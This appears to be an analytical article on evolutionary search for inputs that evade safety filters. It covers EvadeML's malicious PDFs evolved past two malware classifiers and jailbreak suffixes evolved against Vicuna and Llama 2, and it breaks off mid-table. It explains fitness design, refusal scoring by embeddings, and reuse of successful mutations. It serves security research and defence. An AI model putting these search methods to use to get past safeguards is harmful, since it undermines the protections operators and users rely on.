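# Evolutionary and mutation-based search for prompts that get past safety filters

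## How search by mutation and selection works

Evolutionary prompt search is a family of automated methods for finding inputs that get past an AI system's safeguards. A program changes an input, submits it, scores the result, keeps the changed version if it scores well, and repeats. Security researchers use such programs to find weaknesses before criminals do. In 2016, a program called EvadeML evolved malicious PDF files that evaded two malware classifiers. Since 2023, researchers have used similar programs on large language models, the systems that write the text in products such as ChatGPT.

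These programs often work, but it is less clear why, because researchers use the word "evolutionary" both for programs that make thousands of random edits and for programs that start with an attack a person wrote and ask a language model to improve it. If random edits and a good way to score them are enough, defenders should worry about how much a system reveals to someone who queries it many times. If success depends on knowledge that people or language models supplied, defenders have to assume that a well-informed attacker may need very few queries.

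### Filters, jailbreaks and injections

A safety filter is anything that stops a harmful request or output. Sometimes the filter is the language model's own training, in which developers reward it for declining certain requests until it usually does. The model learns to refuse from examples, so it refuses requests worded like those examples but may not refuse oddly worded ones. Many operators add a separate classifier, a program that reads the user's message or the model's reply and outputs a number, such as an estimated probability that the text is harmful. The operator picks a threshold and blocks everything above it. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users, so operators rarely make it as strict as they could.

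A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A request scrambled beyond recognition may avoid a refusal, but it won't get a useful answer. Researchers therefore need an oracle, a separate test of whether a changed prompt still does what the attacker wants. For jailbreaks, the oracle is usually a person or a second language model that reads the answer. The main result in most papers is the attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of test goals) on which the attack succeeds. This rate means little unless the paper also states who or what judged the answers and how many queries the attacker was allowed.

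Prompt injection is an attack on a model's user. The attacker places instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email the user wants summarised, to make the model follow the attacker instead of the user. This works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable marking of which is which. Prompt injection is most dangerous in agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions such as sending messages or running code.

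### The loop

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the general form of an evolutionary algorithm in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*. The program starts with a population of candidates, which might be prompts or files, and scores each one with a fitness function. It then picks parents, favouring high scorers, and makes offspring from them. The two common forms of this variation step are mutation, which changes one parent (for instance, by replacing a word), and crossover, which combines two (for instance, by joining the opening of one prompt to the ending of another). The program scores the offspring, pools them with the existing population, and selects the next generation from the pool. It repeats this cycle until it succeeds or reaches a limit, typically a maximum number of queries.

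The program uses scores twice, to choose parents and to choose survivors. Because old candidates compete with new ones for a place, a program that always keeps the best of the pool can produce many bad mutations without losing its best candidates. It uses one query to score each bad mutation, then discards it.

The loop uses only what its target returns, which makes it a black-box search. This is the main reason it suits attacks on language models. An attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would shift the output and so points towards better inputs. But companies do not release the weights of their commercial models, and Dong and colleagues note that a deployed system may expose only labels, scores or generated responses. Gradients are also harder to use with text, because a word can be replaced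 but not changed by a small amount.

The fitness function can also have several parts. For example, an attacker may want a prompt that both succeeds and looks ordinary, and these aims can conflict. Evolutionary programs often keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on all counts, so the final population offers a range of compromises.

### Fuzzing

Software testers separately developed a similar procedure called fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unexpected inputs to see whether it crashes. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Based Fuzzing Techniques*, trace the first such tool to Barton Miller and colleagues in 1990, and describe the fuzzers built before 2005 as mostly black-box tools that relied on random mutation. A tester supplies a starting input, or seed, such as a valid image file, and the fuzzer flips bits in it, alters numbers, moves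 blocks around or inserts entries from a dictionary. The result should stay mostly valid, because if the program rejects the file immediately, the code that would have processed the rest of it goes untested.

A fuzzer that only mutates its original seeds has variation but no selection. Unless a mutated input happens to cause a crash, the fuzzer makes no progress, however many inputs it tries. Coverage-guided fuzzing, which Huang and colleagues say became important between 2011 and 2015, adds selection. The fuzzer records which parts of its code the program runs for each input. When a mutated input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds that input to the pool of seeds and mutates it in turn. An input that passes one internal check becomes the starting point for passing the next, so small advances accumulate.

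The fuzzer here selects inputs that produce new behaviour and doesn't measure their distance to a goal. This suits bug-finding because a tester doesn't know where the bugs are. It works less well for language models, which have no obvious counterpart to a branch of code that an input reaches for the first time, so an attacker has to select on some other signal. Some recent fuzzers also replace random edits with a mutator model, a language model that rewrites the seed.

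### What "blind" means

The loop has the same structure whether the changes come from random edits or a language model. The usual terms for the difference come from a 1960 paper by the psychologist Donald Campbell. "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes" proposed that people reach new knowledge by producing possibilities without knowing which will work, then keeping the ones that do.

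The word "blind" has caused arguments ever since. Simonton (2022) writes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell offered examples and a few criteria instead of the definition readers wanted. Campbell later tried to replace the word with "unjustified", but the new term didn't catch on. Simonton became the theory's most prolific advocate among psychologists and for years equated blind variation with random variation. He now considers that a distortion of the theory, since Campbell never required variations to be random.

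Simonton repairs the concept of blindness by defining it with a single quantity, *v*, the proposer's prior knowledge of how useful a variation will be. It runs from 0 for ignorance, through about 0.5 for an educated guess, to 1 for full expertise. The closer *v* is to 0, the blinder the variation. One of his examples is James Watson, who used molecular models to work out how the four bases of DNA line up inside the double helix. Watson knew that one of four combinations had to fit but not which, so each had a *v* of about 0.25.

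On this definition, blind variation can be systematic. Simonton counts a scan that works through every possibility in a fixed sequence as blind. Genetic algorithms usually rely on random numbers for blind variation, but only as a convenience. The possibilities also do not have to be equally likely or unlimited. *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (Kronfeldner, 2010) distinguishes undirected, random and unjustified variation, and notes that people confuse whether variation is directed with other questions, such as whether the variants are equally probable or limited by developmental constraints. A program that edits only adjectives, and edits long ones more often than short ones, still varies its prompts blindly if neither tendency is related to what gets past the filter.

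Informed variation, by contrast, produces changes that are more likely to help than random ones, as when a language model trained on discussions of jailbreaks rewrites a failed prompt. Most real systems mix blind and informed variation. Campbell discussed one such mixture, the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program that used a rule to keep any step that made a formula more similar to the desired result. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post about how to read Campbell, quotes him describing this kind of selectivity as "already achieved wisdom of a more general sort". The rule narrows the search, but the program still has to find the answer by blind generation among the remaining possibilities. The blogger and the person he is answering disagree about which part of this process Campbell would have called blind, but the quoted passages fit the reading given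 here fairly well.

Researchers can estimate how informed a proposer is by replacing it with a random one that draws on the same range of edits, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how much worse the search does.

### Twenty switches

A toy problem shows how much a score can help a search. Each switch on a panel of twenty can be right or wrong, and all start wrong. A program flips one switch at random and keeps the change if the score does not fall. Its variation is blind because it picks the switch without any information about which ones are wrong.

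Suppose first that the score is the number of correct switches. This is graded feedback, meaning that it shows partial progress. The first flip always helps. When *i* switches are still wrong, the chance of hitting one of them is *i*/20, so the next improvement takes 20/*i* tries on average. Adding up all the stages gives

$$20\left(\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{19}+\dots+\frac{1}{2}+1\right)=20\sum_{i=1}^{20}\frac{1}{i}\approx 72.$$

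Getting the first ten switches right takes about 13 tries in total, while the last switch alone takes 20, because by then 19 of every 20 flips change a switch that was already correct.

Now suppose that the panel reports only whether all twenty switches are correct. An attacker gets the same yes-or-no feedback when a filter reveals only whether it blocked a prompt. There are 2²⁰ possible settings, so random guessing takes 1,048,576 tries on average. The flip-and-keep program does slightly worse, averaging about 1.11 million tries. Its score stays at zero until all twenty switches are correct, so it keeps every flip and moves through the settings at random. The program and its edits haven't changed, but the less detailed feedback makes the search about fifteen thousand times longer.

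The number of tries also depends on how changes are proposed. Someone who receives the count and flips the switches from left to right, undoing any flip that lowers the score, needs exactly 20 tries. This method uses no more knowledge of which switches are wrong than random flipping does, but it is more than three times as fast because it never retests a switch. Someone who knows in advance that every switch is wrong can flip all 20 at once and finish in one try under either kind of feedback, without any need for selection.

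Each switch here contributes to the score independently, so every correct change raises it. The words of a prompt interact, however, and two changes that each make it worse may together make it work. Campbell noticed the same problem in the Logic Theorist, which could not find roundabout solutions that begin by moving away from the goal. A graded score can therefore trap a search as well as guide it. Keeping a varied population partly remedies this, because some of its members may already have combinations that the search could not reach through steady improvement. The search also relies on knowledge built into the score, since someone had to make a panel that reports the number of correct switches.

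### Price's equation

The population geneticist George Price found a formula for exactly how much selection contributes. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) is about gene frequencies, but he intended the mathematics to cover selection in general, and one of his examples involves no genes. If students' chances of passing a course vary with IQ, and the course does not change their IQs, the formula gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enrol and those who finish.

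Let *q* be some trait of a candidate and *z* its fitness, meaning the number of copies or offspring it leaves. The change in the average trait that selection causes is

$$\Delta\bar{q}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,q)}{\bar{z}},$$

the covariance of fitness and trait divided by mean fitness. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Price remarked that he knew of nobody who had recognised so simple a relation before; Frank (1995) credits Alan Robertson and C. C. Li with finding it independently, in 1966 and 1967. Frank also writes the covariance as a product, the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. Selection on a trait needs both factors: candidates that differ, and a score that tracks the difference.

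Suppose four panels have 2, 4, 6 and 8 switches correct, an average of 5. A program with access to these counts, *q*, discards the two worst panels and replaces each of the others with two copies. The numbers of copies, *z*, are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, with a mean of 1. The average of *z* times *q* is 7, and the product of their means is 5, so the covariance is 2 and the equation gives a rise of 2. This matches the new population of 6, 6, 8 and 8, which averages 7.

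With yes-or-no feedback all four panels fail and score alike. The program has no grounds for favouring any of them, so each leaves one copy. A constant has zero covariance with anything:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z,q)=\overline{zq}-\bar{z}\,\bar{q}=1\times 5-1\times 5=0.$$

The average stays at 5 because selection has no effect until some candidate scores differently from the rest. If the program chose parents at random, the average would rise in some rounds and fall in others, but these changes would cancel out over many rounds.

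Offspring are rarely perfect copies, so Price also gave a fuller version with a second term for the changes between parent and offspring:

$$\Delta\bar{q}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,q)}{\bar{z}}+\frac{\overline{z\,\Delta q}}{\bar{z}}.$$

In a prompt search, the second term represents the variation step. A random flip on a panel with *k* correct switches gains one with probability (20 − *k*)/20 and loses one with probability *k*/20, for an average change of 1 − *k*/10. For the copied panels with 6 and 8 correct, the average changes are +0.4 and +0.2, so mutation adds 0.3 to the 2 that selection contributed. A flip loses an average of 0.5 correct switches on a panel with 15 correct, and 0.9 on a panel with 19. Once more than half the switches are correct, random flips reduce the number correct on average, and all the progress comes from discarding the harmful ones. With a well-informed proposer,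 the term could stay positive to the end.

This bears on a long-running disagreement about whether selection explains anything once knowledge shapes the variation. *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (2013) argues that expertise biases what people come up with, and that these biases, rather than selection among variants, then explain the change. *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013) makes the same argument about culture, against Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who hold that selection requires variation but not random variation. Henrich and colleagues are right that selection can act on variation from any source, since the covariance term doesn't depend on how the candidates arose. It is also true, as the critics argue, that selection accounts for a smaller share of the improvement when the second term is larger. But both terms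 can be large in the same search, so the critics go too far when they conclude that biased variation rules out selection as an explanation.

### Four questions to put to every case

Published attacks rarely come with enough data to apply Price's equation, and the equation leaves some things out even when they do. Four questions cover most of what we would need to know to separate the effects of mutation from those of selection.

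1. What did the search start from? Price's equation describes change and is silent about the starting level. A search that begins with nineteen switches correct has little left to do, however sophisticated its machinery. A jailbreak that a person wrote and tested is a seed of this sort. *The Principle of Blind Variation* argues, following Campbell, that knowledge which guides a search is itself the product of earlier trial and error. That may well be true of human-written jailbreaks, but the trial and error happened before the program ran, and the program should not get the credit for it.

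2. What proposed the changes? The answer may be random edits, a fixed set of operations that a researcher chose, or a mutator model. The most useful evidence is a comparison with a random proposer under the same budget, and papers do not always include one.

3. What feedback did the search get? A classifier's confidence is graded, and a bare refusal is yes-or-no. The boundary is softer than it looks, because an attacker who receives only text can have another model rate how close the text comes to the goal, and so build a graded score out of replies that never contained one.

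4. Who defined success? A person, a classifier or a language model may do the scoring, and selection will raise whatever goes along with the score. If a judge mistakes confident nonsense for a harmful answer, the population fills up with prompts that elicit confident nonsense, and the reported success rate climbs all the same.

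## Malicious PDFs evolved past two malware classifiers (EvadeML)

EvadeML is a useful first case because it made its edits at random, with none proposed by a language model or human expert. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) tested the program on 500 malicious PDF files that two classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost, both detected at the start. Against each classifier, EvadeML found a version of every file that still attacked the victim's computer but was labelled harmless. The researchers made many decisions that helped the random edits succeed, and the experiment is documented well enough to separate the effects of some of these decisions from the effect of the search.

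### What the two classifiers measured

A PDF file is a collection of objects, such as pages, fonts, images and sometimes JavaScript code. The objects refer to one another, roughly forming a tree. One branch from the root leads to the pages and their contents. Another may hold an action that the PDF reader performs as soon as it opens the file. Malicious PDFs often use such an action to run a script that exploits a bug in the reader. The 500 files in this experiment exploited two old bugs in Adobe's Acrobat Reader and then tried to download more malware.

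The script can be hard to find. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, point out that an attacker can scatter pieces of code through a document's text and assemble them when the file opens. Security software can run each file in a controlled environment and watch what happens, but this takes seconds per file, compared with 28 milliseconds for Šrndić and Laskov's method. PDFrate and Hidost avoid the problem by ignoring what the script does and looking at how the file is built, which tends to differ between malicious and ordinary files.

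*Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2012) introduced the method behind PDFrate, which turns each file into 202 numbers, such as the number of fonts, the total number of pixels in the images and the number of characters in the author's name. The classifier is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to these numbers and votes. PDFrate's score is the share of trees that vote "malicious", and the usual threshold is 0.5. In Smutz and Stavrou's tests, it detected over 99% of malicious files and wrongly flagged at most 0.2% of harmless ones.

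Hidost, which Šrndić and Laskov built, uses the shape of the tree. A structural path is the series of names along the branches from the root to an object, and Hidost records which of 6,087 common paths a file contains. It ignores how often each path occurs. The classifier is a support vector machine, which scores a new file by comparing it with examples kept from training:

$$h(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,e^{-\gamma\,d(x,x_i)}-\rho.$$

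Here *d* is the number of paths found in only one of the two files, and *y* is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a harmless one. Training sets the weights *α* and the offset *ρ*, while *γ* controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Hidost labels a file malicious if the total is positive. In its main test, it missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and wrongly flagged 10 of about 90,000 harmless ones.

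Both teams had also considered evasion. When Smutz and Stavrou gave malicious files the font counts typical of harmless files, PDFrate's error rate rose from 0.14% to 12.26%. Disguising the six most important features raised it to 22.30%. They then scrambled those features in part of the training data so that the trees relied on them less, and concluded that the classifier could withstand this kind of mimicry.

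Šrndić and Laskov went further and copied all the features of the file that Hidost rated most clearly harmless into 5,000 malicious examples. The number of misses rose from 28 to 30. They called this method the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack" but admitted they had no rigorous explanation for why it failed. They also assumed that an attacker could only add content, because removing parts of a file might break the exploit. Both teams ran these tests on the lists of numbers that represent the files, without building actual PDFs.

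### The search

Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can submit any number of files to a fixed classifier and receive a score for each one. The attacker doesn't know the algorithm but has a rough idea of what sort of features it uses. The researchers ran both classifiers on their own machine. For PDFrate they used Mimicus, a copy that Šrndić and Laskov had built from the 135 features with public descriptions. Šrndić and Laskov had used Mimicus in an earlier attack, *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), which, unlike EvadeML, relied on a flaw in how PDFrate extracted its features.

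Each search starts from one malicious file, the seed, and keeps a population of 48 variants for at most 20 generations. EvadeML mutates a variant by changing each object in its tree with probability 0.1. Each change is equally likely to be a deletion, an insertion or a replacement. For an insertion or replacement, the program draws the new object at random from three harmless PDFs. Xu and colleagues had collected 179 harmless files through Google and kept the three that the target classifier scored as most harmless. They left out crossover because mutation alone evaded both classifiers every time.

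Random deletions and replacements often break a PDF, so EvadeML needs an oracle to check that each variant still works as malware. It uses Cuckoo, a program that opens the file in a virtual machine running a vulnerable version of Acrobat Reader and records what the file does. This is much easier than detecting malware in general, because Cuckoo only has to check whether a variant tries to contact the same internet addresses as its seed. The researchers also tried tools that need less computation and look for malicious code without confirming that it runs, but these accept many variants whose exploits no longer work.

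Cuckoo also makes mistakes. Xu and colleagues ran each unmodified seed ten times. A seed's most common behaviour appeared in 95% of its runs on average, but in only half for the least consistent seeds. EvadeML therefore probably discarded some variants that worked.

The fitness function combines the oracle's answer with the classifier's score. Against PDFrate it is

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}0.5-\mathrm{PDFrate}(x) & \text{if the malicious behaviour survives,}\\ \text{the lowest possible score} & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

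Against Hidost, the first line becomes −*h*(*x*). In both cases, a positive fitness means the variant works and the classifier has missed it. A seed that PDFrate scores at 0.998 starts with a fitness of −0.498, which the search has to raise above zero.

The classifier gives a graded score, whereas the oracle gives only a yes-or-no answer. As in the panel-of-switches example, yes-or-no feedback can make a search hopeless when it starts from failure. But each seed here is already working malware, so it passes the oracle's test before the search begins. EvadeML only has to keep the existing exploit working while lowering the classifier's score.

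Giving broken files the lowest possible score fixes a problem in the formula printed for an earlier, smaller pilot, which Xu and colleagues ran on 50 files. The formula in *Poster: Automatically Evading Classifiers* multiplies 0.5 minus the PDFrate score by the oracle's output, which is 1 for a working file and 0 for a broken one. A broken file then has a fitness of zero, while a working file that PDFrate still detects has a negative fitness, so selection would prefer the broken file. The pilot evaded PDFrate on all 50 files anyway, so perhaps the program differed from the printed formula.

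Selection alone might still lose the exploit, because a variant that has stopped working is very unlikely to recover through further random changes. If most of a generation breaks, the search has few working variants left to build on. EvadeML replaces each broken variant with a copy of the original seed, the best variant so far or the best of the previous generation, chosen at random.

The program also reuses successful mutations from one seed on the next. It stores the full sequence of mutations that produced each evasive variant or, if a search fails, the variant that came closest. When it starts on another seed, it replays the stored sequences on that file to create the first population. Xu and colleagues ran the experiment in rounds. If the search failed for a seed in one round, the program tried that seed again in the next, using all the sequences it had stored by then.

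### Every seed evaded both classifiers

EvadeML took four rounds and just under six days on one desktop computer to get all 500 seed files past PDFrate, an average of 16 minutes a seed. Doing the same against Hidost took two rounds and about two days, or 5 minutes a seed. Most of that time went on the sandbox, which could test about 1,000 files an hour, so the averages correspond to roughly 250 variants a seed against PDFrate and 80 against Hidost. EvadeML found 16,985 evasive variants for PDFrate and 2,859 for Hidost.

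We can't use the averages to estimate how long an attacker with a single file would need, because later searches reused what earlier ones had found. The pilot, which isn't described as reusing earlier results, took about 16 hours to get 50 files past PDFrate and 14 to get them past Hidost, or 19 and 17 minutes per seed. The comparison is loose because the pilot also used a higher mutation rate and a different version of Windows, but it suggests that reuse made the search faster and wasn't necessary for success, at least on those 50 files.

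Xu and colleagues chose their 500 seeds from a public archive of 10,980 malicious PDFs. Most of the others dropped out because the sandbox couldn't reproduce their network activity, a reason unrelated to how easily they might evade a classifier. In the last selection step, PDFrate detected 1,378 of the remaining 1,384 files, but Hidost detected only 502, missing nearly two thirds before EvadeML had mutated any of them. PDFrate had an advantage because its training data included 5,000 malicious files from the same archive. Still, Hidost did far worse here than on its designers' own collection, where it missed 44 of 38,207. High accuracy on one collection of malware was evidently a poor guide to performance on another, even without an attacker who adapted to the classifier.

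The stored histories show roughly how many mutations the search had to accumulate. Xu and colleagues replayed each successful history on all 500 seeds. Against PDFrate, two single-mutation histories worked on 162 seeds between them. About a third of the files therefore needed only one mutation, which random edits to the original file would eventually have found without any selection. Another set of 15 histories, none longer than 45 steps, covered 400 seeds. The last 100 seeds took 57 histories of between 48 and 354 steps. The seeds that short histories worked on were mostly those that PDFrate had rated less confidently as malicious.

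EvadeML found only five single changes that got past Hidost, each on one or two seeds, while one 61-step sequence of changes worked on 334 seeds. Selection probably contributed more here, because almost every file needed several changes together and the score let the program keep useful changes as it found them.

A mutation history can contain many more steps than the evasion needed. The longest history against Hidost had 85 steps and worked on 198 seeds, but it changed only 23 of Hidost's features across them. Xu and colleagues note that 23 steps would have been enough, and probably fewer, since deleting one object also removes the paths below it. The other steps were useless or redundant, and they survived because the fitness function doesn't penalize useless changes. A variant with one helpful mutation and five useless ones passes all six to its offspring.

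### Fonts, metadata and other accidents

In the example that Xu and colleagues examined most closely, EvadeML inserted pages from a harmless document, and PDFrate's score fell from 0.998 to 0.43. The page count rose from 1 to 68 and the font count from 0 to 70. The file grew to about fourteen times its original size, but the exploit behaved exactly as before.

To find out which of these changes mattered, the researchers altered one feature at a time in both the original file and the evasive one. Changing only the font count in the original file, from 0 to 70, lowered the score by 0.114 to 0.884, still well above the threshold. Resetting only the font count in the evasive file, from 70 to 0, raised the score by 0.392 to about 0.82, enough for PDFrate to detect the file again. The extra fonts were therefore necessary for this file to evade PDFrate, but not enough by themselves. Their effect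 depended on the other features that the inserted pages had changed, and a single insertion changed all of them together.

PDFrate came to rely on the font count because it differed between malicious and ordinary files in the training data. Almost every ordinary document has fonts, but people who write malicious PDFs rarely include text, because the exploit doesn't need any. The font count has no real connection with malice, and anyone can add a font to a malicious file.

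In 2012, Smutz and Stavrou identified the font count as PDFrate's most important feature, and their test showed how much disguising it could weaken the classifier. EvadeML found the same weakness four years later without information about which features PDFrate used. Someone who had read the 2012 paper could have made a good first guess and might have needed very few queries.

Most of the changes that fooled Hidost were equally superficial. EvadeML added metadata, which normally describes a document's author and software, to 2,507 of the 2,859 evasive variants. Šrndić and Laskov had listed metadata among the strongest signs of a harmless file and explained that malware writers leave it out to keep their files small. Leaving out metadata, like leaving out fonts, was a habit of the people who made the malicious training examples, and an attacker didn't have to follow it.

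PDFrate's JavaScript count fell in 10,728 of the 16,985 evasive variants, and the scripts still ran. PDFrate's designers, Smutz and Stavrou, had thought attackers might find it hard to alter features related to JavaScript, since most exploits depend on a script. But the feature counted occurrences of a keyword that Acrobat Reader did not need in order to run the script. EvadeML exposed this untested assumption without any information about the keyword, by deleting objects at random and keeping the files that still worked.

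The deletions also undermine the claim that attackers can only add content. Of the variants that evaded Hidost, 2,098 involved removing something. The remaining 761 only added features, which is the type of attack that Hidost had seemed able to resist. Šrndić and Laskov had tried only one such attack, copying everything from one harmless file, and its failure is little evidence about the huge number of other combinations. EvadeML could test many of them and use the score to decide which to pursue. Xu and colleagues warn that it is dangerous to call a classifier robust just because particular manual attacks have failed. However, current attacks that query malware detectors still only insert dummy harmless features, according to *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (2025).

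Removing the weak features would not be an adequate defence. Smutz and Stavrou found that removing the font count from PDFrate raised its error rate only from 0.14% to 0.21%, because so many other features carried similar information. But most of those features are just as easy to change. EvadeML altered 68 features in its attack on PDFrate, and Xu and colleagues caution that the ones it left alone aren't necessarily safer. They expected a robust classifier to need features tied to what a file does, so that an attacker could not change them without giving up the attack. The other obvious defences are to hide the score or retrain the classifier on evasive files, and a later section covers how well they work.

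### Evading one classifier through another

Xu and colleagues also tested the variants evolved against each classifier on the other. Files evolved to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 seeds, while files evolved to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only 2. The slides from the researchers' 2016 conference talk give 387 instead of 388.

The asymmetry comes from what each classifier measures. To evade Hidost, a variant has to gain or lose whole branches of its tree, which also changes the counts and positions that PDFrate uses. Adding many objects of common kinds may be enough to evade PDFrate, but this has little effect on which paths exist, even though it changes the counts a lot.

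It is hard to say which classifier was more robust. EvadeML evaded Hidost about three times as fast, probably because its mutations act directly on Hidost's features, since deleting an object deletes the corresponding path. In PDFrate, the same deletion can also shift the recorded positions of other objects, so mutations can interfere with one another's effects. Yet an attacker who could query only PDFrate would have had almost no success against Hidost, while one who could query only Hidost would have evaded PDFrate with more than three quarters of their files.

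The second attacker needs no score from PDFrate. He can run the search on a classifier that gives detailed feedback and use the results against one that gives none. This does not work against every target. The slides report that only 3 of the 500 files evolved against Hidost got past Gmail's malware filter, although 135 of 380 files got through in a further test and 179 in another.

### How much of the search was blind

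EvadeML chose which objects to change, how to change them and which donor object to use without any information about what would help. By Simonton's definition, the mutations in a first search were about as blind as a working program could make them. The seeds were functioning malware, but both classifiers detected all of them, so the search had to find all the changes needed to evade detection.

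Xu and colleagues chose the kind of change EvadeML could make, and the program searched for specific changes that worked. They had it edit objects in the PDF's tree because they knew that both classifiers used the structure of the file. They say they would have mutated the JavaScript instead if a classifier had examined that. They thought an attacker could reasonably know which kind of features a classifier used, since it can extract only so many from a file without running it.

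The donor files also helped the search. People had selected them because the target classifier rated them among the most harmless files available, so inserting a randomly chosen object from one tended to make the malicious file more like a harmless one. In Price's equation, this improvement would appear in the second term, which covers the effect of mutation before selection acts. Its size is unknown because Xu and colleagues do not report the average effect of a mutation. They could have measured the donors' contribution by repeating the experiment with objects from other malicious files.

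Reusing mutation histories gradually made the variation informed. One 61-step history worked on 334 of the 500 seeds, so it would have about a two-in-three chance of working on a seed picked at random from that set. This corresponds to a *v* of roughly 0.67, which is higher than Simonton's educated guess. Unlike the choice of donor files, this knowledge came from the program's own blind mutation and selection on earlier seeds. It is a small example of Campbell's idea that the knowledge guiding a search is the product of earlier trial and error. Because the later searches began with solutions to very similar problems, the 500 successes are not independent demonstrations of blind search.

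The oracle and the replacement of broken variants were also designed, but they gave the program no indication of which changes would fool a classifier. They stopped it from pursuing changes that fooled the classifier by destroying the malware, which is the easiest way to make a malicious file look harmless. Without them, the search could have reached a perfect success rate with files that did nothing.

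The experiment did not include a version with selection switched off. Xu and colleagues call their method "essentially a random search algorithm", and the 162 seeds that needed only one change suggest that unguided sampling would have worked fairly often against PDFrate. The Hidost results make it unlikely that sampling would have been enough against that classifier. A later attack on the same files and classifiers, *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017), did include a purely random baseline, though its main purpose was to search without seeing the classifiers' scores.

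Xu and colleagues reasoned that if random edits can evade a classifier, a motivated attacker can too. They cautioned that if the edits fail, the classifier may still be weak, because a skilled person can make changes that a random search would never reach, and a larger budget or a better set of mutations might have succeeded.

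## Jailbreaks from random changes (Open Sesame and Best-of-N)

EvadeML had a score from its target and a sandbox to check its results, but attacks on language models often have neither. In 2023 and 2024, researchers still jailbroke several models with random edits that used no knowledge of language or earlier jailbreaks. Open Sesame computed a graded score from the model's replies and used it to breed prompts. Best-of-N kept trying random edits without breeding, so it shows what variation can do when changes don't accumulate from one attempt to the next.

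### Scoring a refusal

In *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023) evolved suffixes, strings that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. They wanted a universal suffix that works on almost any request, so that an attacker would need to run the search only once.

Each candidate is a sequence of 20, 40 or 60 tokens, which are the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model divides text into. The program builds its first population from tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. To choose a parent, it picks two candidates at random and takes the fitter one. Crossover cuts two parents at a random point and swaps their endings, and mutation replaces random tokens with other random tokens. The best fifth of each generation survives unchanged. None of these steps depends on what a token means, and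 the resulting suffixes are gibberish.

The fitness function is the clever part. Earlier in 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues had published an attack that raises the probability of the model opening its reply with an agreeable phrase, but it needs the model's weights to calculate gradients. Lapid and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only the reply. They pass it to a text embedder, a separate neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, or vector. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program then compares the reply's vector *u* with the vector *v* of a target reply that agrees to the request:

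$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. A suffix's fitness is its average result over 50 requests, and the program draws new ones from the training set each time.

This score can rank suffixes even when every reply is a refusal. Suppose two suffixes fail on all 50 requests, but one produces curt refusals that average 0.31 and the other produces longer, more engaged refusals that average 0.34. Open Sesame would favor the second. This may be a mistake, since a refusal that describes the request in detail could also be close to the target. But selection can still work if the higher-scoring suffix is the better one more often than not.

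Lapid and colleagues tested Vicuna-7b and LLaMA2-7b-chat, two open models with about seven billion parameters each. Each search ran for 100 generations with 10, 20 or 30 suffixes per generation, which took 50,000, 100,000 or 150,000 queries. On requests held back from the search, the evolved suffixes succeeded 90.7% to 98.4% of the time against Vicuna and 95.5% to 99.7% against Llama 2. Without a suffix, the rates were 0.6% and 16.3%. Tripling the number of queries made no consistent difference. Lapid and colleagues do not report the success rate of the random suffixes in the first generation, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from selection.

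### What the judge counted

Open Sesame judged replies by text matching, counting a reply as a success if it began with a set phrase and contained none of five refusal phrases. Lapid and colleagues had told the model to open with that phrase if it knew the answer and with a different one if it did not. People therefore supplied part of the attack, and the search only had to make the model switch from one prescribed opening to the other.

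A reply can pass this test without being useful. One reply that the paper counts as a success answers a request about poisoning a water supply with what looks like advice on spraying crops against insects.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) gives better evidence of this gap. It describes a similar attack, which evolved suffixes to make a model's first word an agreeable one. Very long suffixes, of around 60 tokens, often produced the agreeable word and then an answer to some unrelated request. Open Sesame's judge would have accepted many of those answers.

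The ranking of the two models is also suspicious, because Open Sesame reports slightly more success against Llama 2 than against Vicuna, while other attacks have had much less. In the results that Andriushchenko and colleagues collected, one method succeeded on every request against a larger version of Vicuna and on only 10% against the Llama 2 model that Lapid and colleagues used. Open Sesame's figures are best read as the share of replies that began agreeably, and the share that contained anything harmful could be much lower.

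### One suffix and a human-written template

Andriushchenko and colleagues used an even simpler search. Their program works on a single 25-token suffix. It changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to start its reply with the agreeable word. This is the flip-and-keep program from the panel-of-switches example. The graded score came from the models' own probabilities, which anyone can read from an open model and which OpenAI's interface partly revealed at the time. The program made up to 10,000 changes per attempt. GPT-4 judged the replies, and only ten out of ten counted as a success.

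The suffix went inside a template, a long set of instructions that the researchers had written to make the model comply. They also tried starting the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request, much as EvadeML replayed old mutations on new files. They reported these stages separately for many of their models:

| Model and template | Template alone | With random search | With search from a reused suffix |
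|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
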